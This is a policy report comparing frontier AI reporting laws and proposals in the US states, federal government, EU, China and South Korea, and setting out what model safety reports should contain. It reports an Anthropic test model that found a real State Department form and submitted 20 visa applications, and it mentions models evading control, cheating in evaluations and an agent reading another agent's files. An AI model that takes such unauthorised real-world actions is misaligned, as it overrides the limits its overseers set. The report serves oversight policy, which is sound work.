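Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. The law took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

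Only large frontier developers must report periodically. They must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they have made of whether their own use of their frontier models could lead to a catastrophe. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and explains to the office in writing. Cal OES reproduces the rule on the page through which it receives reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

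The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

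The wording gives developers a good deal of discretion. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use. But each developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides how often to assess those risks. It also chooses the schedule for sending summaries. If it chose to report once a year, the office would have to argue that a year was unreasonable. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how often they arrive.

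Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the office. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to the statute's text as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed, explains that legislators had limited some categories to events that cause harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of an unreleased model without triggering an incident report. A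 model's deception of its developer counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The state's Attorney General can go to court to seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The $1 million maximum is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so the law depends more on companies' concern for their reputations and on the whistleblowers it protects than on the fine.

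The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to fires, earthquakes and cyberattacks. It does not test AI models and has no long record of test results to compare with a developer's claims. It could make up for this by sharing what it receives with a body that has such a record. The statute expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries of internal use. The yearly report that the office must send the legislature from January 2027 covers only incidents, so it will not include the summaries either. These summaries are the kind of regular, confidential report that a monitoring body would most want, but California has made no clear provision for such a body to read them.

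Under SB 53, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then comply with that instead. This avoids double filing without Congress having to override state law. It applies only to incidents, so developers would still have to send the summaries to the state.

### New York and Illinois

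New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large frontier developers, again those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

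A company that has to report the same incident in both states therefore has to tell New York 12 days before its Californian deadline. It is likely to send both reports by New York's deadline, because once it has written one it has little reason to delay the other.

The reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's experience should help, because its staff already handle confidential information from companies, and banks must notify them of serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. But they have no comparable experience with AI models, so the new office will have to hire people who do.

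In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York.

The Trump administration has tried to discourage such laws. A December 2025 executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify those it should refer to a task force set up to challenge them in court. Only Congress or a court can displace a state law, however, and SB 53 was still in force a year after the order.

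### What the administration asks of companies

Trump's main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, creates no reporting duty. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack and defend computer systems.

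Biden's order instead used a threshold based on training compute. A company can calculate that before training begins, so it knows in advance whether it must report. A threshold based on hacking ability fits the danger better because it would catch a small model with unusual skills. But nobody can apply it until there is a model to test, so it is of little use for early warning.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but it doesn't rule out a duty to report. The White House's September request to keep new models from British testers showed that the text doesn't fully describe what happens in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company that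 needs federal contracts or export licences may not feel free to decline a voluntary request.

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan that is built on independent audits and internal controls and continues self-regulation. A few days later Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

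An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. After Anthropic made it public in October, the task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. California's definition would probably not have covered the applications, since nobody was hurt.

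Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. The charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defence for research and engineering, will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. But according to a White House account, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

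The demand therefore lacks most of the elements of a legal duty. No statute defines an incident, the only deadline is "immediately", and there is no set penalty. Companies still have strong reasons to cooperate with officials who can cause them trouble, and Michael's system may receive more incident reports than California does. But a company in doubt can decide that an event was not an incident, and officials would find it hard to show that it had broken a rule.

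In early December the task force agreed its first deadlines with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and none of the five requires a company to report to the government. The monitoring teams and auditors could still improve later reports by giving companies better information to include.

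### Bills in Congress

Congress had not enacted any of the main proposals by early December 2026. Any bill it does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. The texts still indicate what a federal duty might look like and how far opinion has moved within a few months.

The sequence began in June with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covered frontier models and other subjects, from workforce training to international standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified the requirements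 for frontier models as the most important part for many developers. A summary by Trahan's office shows that the draft would also have established CAISI, the federal testing centre, in law for the first time. That would have protected the centre from abolition by a future administration.

On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees the same day. The bill contains the most detailed federal reporting duty proposed since 2024.

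The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's training threshold of 10^26 operations, then classifies developers by revenue and spending on AI development. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Including spending improves on California's test, because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model long before it earns $500 million a year.

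The bill would require large developers to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at least every three months. This requirement resembles the one in California's SB 53, but the wording differs in two ways. A developer could adopt another schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed to it. The bill would also require a summary of "an assessment" rather than "any assessment", and this change suggests that the developer must carry one out.

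Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Unlike California's definition of such an incident, this one covers stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is killed or injured. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

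The penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a report that arrived 30 days late could cost $30 million. Large developers would also have to register each year or pay $10,000 for every day they operated a frontier model unregistered.

The July text bans knowingly false statements in the public report that a developer issues with a new model but, oddly, not in the confidential summaries or the incident reports. A developer that lied in those could still be prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements to the government. Even so, extending the ban would be simple, and California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public documents.

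Unlike SB 53, the bill pairs reporting with a power to act, so a warning in a quarterly summary could lead to a suspension. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

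The bill's connection to monitoring is weaker. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's reports and would work in the same department as CAISI. But the June draft would have established CAISI, while the summary of this bill lists no such provision, and the bill relies on licensed private organisations to assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary would need an arrangement with CAISI's testers to learn whether the reports were plausible.

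The ninth section of the July bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing or incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state laws this would displace. States would keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

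By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte, the original lead sponsor, has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Developers may well dislike the new version because they could owe separate reports to the federal government, California, New York and Illinois. Under the older approach, reporting could have stopped for months if Congress overrode the state laws at once, because the July text gave the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a way to receive reports.

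Two more proposals appeared in early December, and neither would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but note that most of its measures would not apply for 18 months.

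The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining reporting and monitoring in one body, because the evaluators could see a company's work directly and rely less on what the company reports. It would also require the most spending from CAISI, which has a small budget.

Other bills are narrower. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one from 25 June that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. If developers had to report such a capability as soon as they found it, the bill would fill the gap the hypothetical case exposed between quarterly filings.

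*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 September that a new Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. The FTC has long experience of punishing companies that deceive consumers, but it is not a testing body, so it would be better at proving that a company had broken a promise than at judging what a model could do.

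Most AI bills stall well before a final vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor as of September. One of them combined transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. For at least the next few months, reporting duties in the United States will come from state law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, a provider may have to send the notice before it has a model. The provider can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite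 crossing the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The notice contains little information about what the model can do. Companies that follow the Code of Practice, which is one way of complying with the act, give more detail in a Safety and Security Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

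Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is about to replace the current one. They must give the AI Office each update within five business days of finishing it. The scheme combines a milestone report, a material-change report and an infrequent periodic report.

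Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act and show the Commission by other means that it does, but it has not committed to the code's timetable.

Serious incidents fall under the act itself. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. The code turns this into deadlines for the first report:

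- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Under the European list, the theft of model weights counts as a serious incident whether or not anyone is hurt. The European deadline for reporting a breach is ten days shorter than California's general reporting deadline.

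The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office began sending requests for information that month. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or €1.5 billion. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

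The main weakness is that most of these duties apply only if a model reaches the European market. If an American company keeps a model for its own researchers in California, it will generally produce no Model Report, however capable the model is. California's law covers this case, but its reports go to an office that cannot test them. The AI Office has the legal powers that the Californian office lacks, although doubts about its staffing remain.

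### China and South Korea

Reporting duties in China and South Korea address different concerns. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that 302 generative services had completed filing by the end of 2024. In practice, a company must complete the filing before it can offer such a service to the public, so the process works much like a licence. The tests concentrate on the service's output, including on politics. A model used only internally does not need a filing. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to Western laws on frontier AI. Operators of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce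 risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### The duties compared

The table gives the status of each duty or proposal as of December 2026. The last column shows whether the recipient can test models or compare developers.

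| Law, order or bill | What companies owe, and when | Recipient | Status in December 2026 | Is the recipient equipped to monitor AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule (US) | One survey in 2024; quarterly notices proposed | Bureau of Industry and Security | Revoked in January 2025; rule never final | Partly: experienced in industry surveys, not in testing models |
| SB 53 (California) | Internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force | No |
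| RAISE Act (New York) | Incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not yet: experienced in supervision, new to AI |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Duties similar to the other state laws; annual audits from 2028 | State authorities | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No: it relies on outside auditors |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Nothing compulsory; access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA and other agencies | In force | Yes, for cyber capabilities |
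| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Incidents "immediately", with no statute behind the demand | System under Emil Michael | Under construction | Only with help from the testing agencies |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Duties for frontier developers, later reworked in the FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Discussion draft | Yes, if CAISI had the staff |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (US) | Internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Not passed; since revised | Only if linked to CAISI |
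| Senate disclosure bill (US) | Disclosures by certain AI companies | FTC, as enforcer | Not passed | No |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Notice within two weeks; Model Report by release, updated at least every six months; incidents within 2 to 15 days | AI Office | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Partly: strong powers, doubtful staffing |
| Interim Measures (China) | Assessment and filing for public services | Cyberspace Administration | In force | Mainly for content |
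| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force; no fines in the first year | Partly: the country has a separate AI safety institute |

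## What a report on a model should contain

The laws and bills above mostly do not specify what a report should contain. California's SB 53, for example, requires a summary of certain risk assessments but does not list what the summary must cover. Fuller lists appear in two research proposals, in the US Commerce Department's abandoned rule and in the EU's Model Report.

The oldest is the training-run report that Mulani and Whittlestone designed for the British government in 2023. The first half covers capability evaluations:

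- the model's intended uses, and its scores on the tasks the company expects it to perform
- every evaluation the company has run, with results, including tests for harmful tendencies and for dangerous abilities such as attacking computer systems, spreading copies of itself and designing weapons
- the size and scope of the evaluation effort, who took part, and which safeguards were active

The second half covers computing power:

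- the number of operations used and the training time, for example in chip-hours
- the number and type of chips, and how they are networked
- where the machines are and who provides them

The company would deliver the report before training, during training, before deployment and after deployment, making the same document more complete each time. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the first version at least a month before training and the third at least a month before deployment.

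*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information a report should contain into three categories. The first, development and deployment, covers current and upcoming training runs, including architecture, data and computing power, as well as the model's applications and usage statistics. The second, risks and harms, covers safety tests, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The third, mitigations, covers technical safeguards and the company's own procedures, including when those procedures failed. Kolt and colleagues also drew up much more detailed lists for cyber security and biology. The cyber list includes an inventory of the software used in training, and the biology list includes all the biological data the model was trained on.

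Under the Commerce Department's proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email a short notice rather than fill in a form of this kind, and the bureau would then send it questions. These would cover at least training, the model's weights and red-team tests, as in Biden's order, and anything else that bore on safety or national security. The bureau could give the company 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to clarifying questions.

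The Model Report, set out in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is the most demanding of the four because the company must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must also describe the model, document its tests and safeguards, attach any reports by outside evaluators, and explain whether the model changes the wider picture of risk.

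| Item | Mulani and Whittlestone | Kolt and colleagues | Commerce proposal | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes, from red-team tests | Yes |
| Planned development | Yes | Yes | Yes, six months ahead | In outline, six months ahead |
| Safeguards | Only those active during tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, with their limitations |
| Amount of training compute | Yes | Yes | Only that it exceeds 10^26 | No |
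| Chips and their location | Yes | Yes | For large clusters | No |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test conditions | In part | In part | No | Yes |
| Security of the weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use after release | No | Yes | No | In part |
| Energy used | Suggested as an extra | No | No | No |
| All biological training data | No | Yes | No | No |
| Who owns and holds the weights | No | No | Yes | No |
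| Use in developing other models | No | No | No | Yes |
| Random samples from tests | No | No | No | Yes |
| Argument that the risks are acceptable | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the first three items appear in all four lists, and the last six appear in one list each. A "no" for the Commerce proposal means only that the rule did not name the item, since the bureau could have asked about it under its fourth topic. The most surprising gap is that the Model Report omits training compute. A separate chapter of the code covers the technical documentation that all providers must keep, which under the AI Act includes training compute.

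### Training compute and hardware

A monitoring body can use the training compute to judge how much larger a run is than earlier ones. Over several years, it can also work out how much capability companies are getting from the same amount of computation. It can check the reported total against the hardware details. Suppose that 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 120 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed. They would perform about 4.1 × 10^26 operations. If the company had reported a tenth of that, officials could ask it to explain the difference.

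An honest company can still report a misleading figure, because there is more than one way to count operations. Much of the arithmetic in training is a multiplication followed by an addition. The Commerce proposal counted each such pair as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26 and conclude it was below the threshold. The proposal also defined training to include the fine-tuning that follows pre-training. Without that definition, a company could leave fine-tuning out of the total.

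Computing power is one of the easiest items to report. Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out that companies already have the figures, since they must plan and budget for it before they start training. The Commerce Department estimated that its whole survey would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to answer, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the work would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

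The Commerce proposal would also have collected information from the owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. When a developer rents its machines, a monitoring body could learn about the hardware from both the developer and the owner, which would make a mistake by either one easier to spot.

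### Planned training runs and intended uses

An account of planned runs mainly helps a monitoring body schedule its work. The body can see when testers will be busy, whether several companies expect large models in the same quarter, and how much the next model will depend on untried methods. Companies can easily produce a schedule, but they also postpone runs, stop them early or combine two into one. A monitoring body that treated every plan as a commitment would overestimate how much was coming, and a company that feared punishment for changing its plans would describe them vaguely. The EU code avoids both problems by treating statements about future developments as subject to change.

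The code also requires a forecast, which goes in the company's safety framework rather than the Model Report. Signatories must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must give its assumptions. A good forecast takes more work than a schedule, but it becomes more useful with time, because after two or three years the AI Office could compare each company's forecasts with what happened. If a company had repeatedly expected dangerous capabilities a year later than they arrived, officials would know that its next estimate was probably too late as well.

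A list of intended uses helps officials judge who should prepare for a model. If three developers are about to sell models for medical diagnosis, the medicines regulator should hear about it before hospitals start buying them. Reporting intended uses takes a company little extra work, because it needs the information to sell the model. But a general-purpose model will do many things its developer never planned, and the list won't show how people will misuse it.

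A more informative report describes how the company wants the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* sets out what signatories must provide, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which subjects it should refuse. These details help diagnose failures. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files without asking. If its specification allows this, the company made a poor design choice. If the specification forbids it, training failed to produce the behaviour the company wanted, and other models trained the same way may have the same fault.

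### Capability evaluations and how the company ran them

Officials will most want to read the evaluation results in a report, but these are also the easiest part to misinterpret, because a model's score depends on the tools, time and prompting that testers gave it. The same model can look harmless in one company's report and alarming in another's.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the size of this effect by giving agents different budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For cyber security tasks, AISI estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. The most capable models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. A minister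 who saw only the first figure would underestimate how much of a computer attack AI could carry out for a user willing to pay for more tokens.

The gap arises because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If every company had tested its models on this attack with 10 million tokens, all of them would have reported failure, and officials might have concluded that the capability did not exist.

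Low budgets also make progress look slower, since newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the year AISI studied, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A doubling that seemed to take eight months at the lower budget would take five at the higher one. On a set of health questions, though, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

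A report should state why unsuccessful runs ended. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that a score can level off because the test limits the number of steps or the time allowed, even though the model could have used more. Requiring companies to raise the budget until the score stops rising may therefore not be enough.

There is also a good case for low fixed budgets. In its work on time horizons, the AI Security Institute (AISI) kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, recent models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap understated what the models could do but allowed a fair comparison between them. Reports could include one score at a low budget that stays the same from year to year and another at a high budget that shows what a determined user could achieve. High-budget tests are expensive, since one attempt at each of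 80 tasks uses up to 4 billion tokens at the higher of AISI's budgets, compared with at most 200 million at the lower. A law could reasonably limit these tests to the few capabilities that worry governments most.

The number of attempts a model gets at each task also affects its score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' model reports with the EU code's standard for drawing out a model's full abilities. The practices it recorded included cyber tests with flexible token limits and weapons-related tests scored by "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task on 20 percent of attempts has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. A company could report either percentage as the model's score.

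McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned such points into a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. A report should identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to get the best performance from the model. It should also describe how the testers graded answers, how many times they ran the test, and how well people did on it. McCaslin and colleagues found that companies' public reports often omitted such basic details. Some compared a model with "average" humans without explaining how expert those humans were. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, similarly concluded that evaluation reports in general often left essential questions unanswered.

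An example from McCaslin and colleagues shows why the details matter. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a published test about laboratory protocols, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement. But a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, which it can't do with open-ended ones. A reader who compared o3's score with an older model's score on the original test could conclude that o3 was worse at biology when it was better.

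The checklist also includes questions about how the company reached its conclusions, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release, whether anyone disagreed about what they meant, and what result would have changed the company's mind. These take almost no effort to answer, and a monitoring body could learn a good deal from them. If a company had three weeks to study its biology results for one model and two days for the next, officials should ask why. The checklist doesn't measure the quality of the tests themselves, so a company could satisfy every item by fully describing a poor test.

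The Model Report covers most of these conditions and, unlike the other three lists, requires the company to send at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs with each relevant evaluation. Officials can then see whether the model failed because the task was too hard, because it refused or because a tool broke. But five samples are too few to catch rare behaviour. If a model tries to cheat in 2 percent of its runs, five samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including a case, and officials would need around 150 to have a 95 percent chance. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for more samples afterwards.

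### Safeguards and the security of the weights

A description of safeguards helps a monitoring body estimate the difference between what a model can do and what an ordinary user can get it to do. To make that estimate, officials need results for the same model with and without its safeguards. The Model Report requires this comparison of risks, along with an account of each safeguard's limitations. McCaslin and colleagues warn against reporting results only from models with safeguards in place, because a model may be much more dangerous once someone bypasses them.

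The share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks is the figure usually reported, but it makes the safeguard seem more protective than it is. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal. The figure also depends heavily on who did the testing. An outside team with two months and detailed knowledge of the filter will find more weaknesses than a contractor with a list of standard tricks, so the report should state how long the testers had and what they knew. Good safeguard tests are among the more expensive parts of a report because they take skilled people many days, but a responsible company will run them anyway.

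If someone steals a model's weights, most of its safeguards no longer matter. A monitoring body can use a company's account of its security to judge which attackers could realistically steal the weights, and whether the protection has kept pace with the model's abilities. The EU code requires the company to name the kinds of attacker its defences should stop and explain how its measures stop them. The Commerce proposal would also have required companies to report who owned and held the weights. This is useful to know because each additional holder, such as a cloud company or a business partner, is another place the weights could be stolen from.

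A company may list many security measures, such as encrypting its weights and screening its staff, yet leave an old copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. An independent security review is better evidence than a list, and the Model Report must include any that are available. Describing the measures takes little work, but the description is itself a security risk. Kolt and colleagues would have companies list the known vulnerabilities in the software and hardware they use, and that list would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. It would be safer for companies to report how many serious vulnerabilities remain open and for how long, and to keep the details on site for inspectors to read.

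### Use inside the company and after release

The EU Model Report is the only one of the four that explicitly covers the use of a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It is due around the time of release, which may be months after that use began. A simple entry on internal deployment would give the date it started, the teams using the model, what the model can do without human approval, and how the company monitors its use. A monitoring body could then tell whether a model that nobody outside the company has seen can already change important systems. The number of staff with access is a poor measure of how much the model is used, because one engineer can run hundreds of agents. A company will have most of these facts in its access records, though someone must collect them from different teams. AI's contribution to research is harder to measure and needs separate fields.

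After release, far more people use a model than any test could include. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists the data that governments could request at this stage. The simplest is the number of users and the total volume of use. Breakdowns by industry and region could show, for instance, that most banks depend on one model. The list also includes how often applications give the model tools such as a web browser, how many requests the company refuses and how many accounts it closes for misuse.

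To interpret misuse figures, a monitoring body needs the total number of requests and the dates on which the company changed its filter. If refusals of hacking requests double in a month, there may be more attackers, or the company may have tightened its filter or doubled its customers. Stein and colleagues noted that a company required to report the misuse it detects has a reason to detect less of it. The form could reduce this temptation by also requiring the company to describe how it looks for misuse.

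How much work reporting usage takes depends on who has the information. A company that runs its own model already counts usage to charge for it. But many people reach a model through another firm's product, as users of the language app Duolingo Max did with GPT-4, and the developer may not know what they use it for. Breakdowns by industry would then require work from those firms too. If the developer has published the weights, people can run the model on their own machines and nobody can count them all. Privacy also limits what companies should hand over. Stein and colleagues favoured totals for most purposes and proposed sharing conversation records only if they were anonymous and the users had agreed.

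### A specimen report

The table below is a one-page report on the model used earlier to compare quarterly and milestone reports. The company files one version a month before training starts on 1 September and another a month before the release on 15 July. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Before training (1 August) | Before release (15 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.1 × 10^26 operations planned | 4.7 × 10^26 in pre-training; 1.5 × 10^26 in post-training |
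| Hardware | 100,000 chips for 120 days, at one rented site | Same chips and site; pre-training took 136 days |
| Next large run | None planned | Starts in October, about three times as large |
| Intended uses | Programming and office work | Also finding weaknesses in customers' software |
| Hacking test: 80 tasks, one attempt each, safeguards off | Previous model: 30% at 2.5 million tokens per task, 38% at 50 million | 45% at 2.5 million, 70% at 50 million and still rising |
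| Dangers not tested | Not yet decided | Several agents working together |
| Safeguards | Same filter as the previous model | New filter; outside testers beat it 3 times in 200 attempts over two weeks |
| Security of the weights | Should stop criminals, but not states | Unchanged |
| Internal deployment | None | Since February: 900 researchers; agents may start experiments without approval |
| Use after release | Not applicable | Monthly counts of requests, refusals and closed accounts will follow |
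| Anything else that matters | A new training method may cut costs by a third | In May, an agent in a test read another agent's private files; cause unknown |

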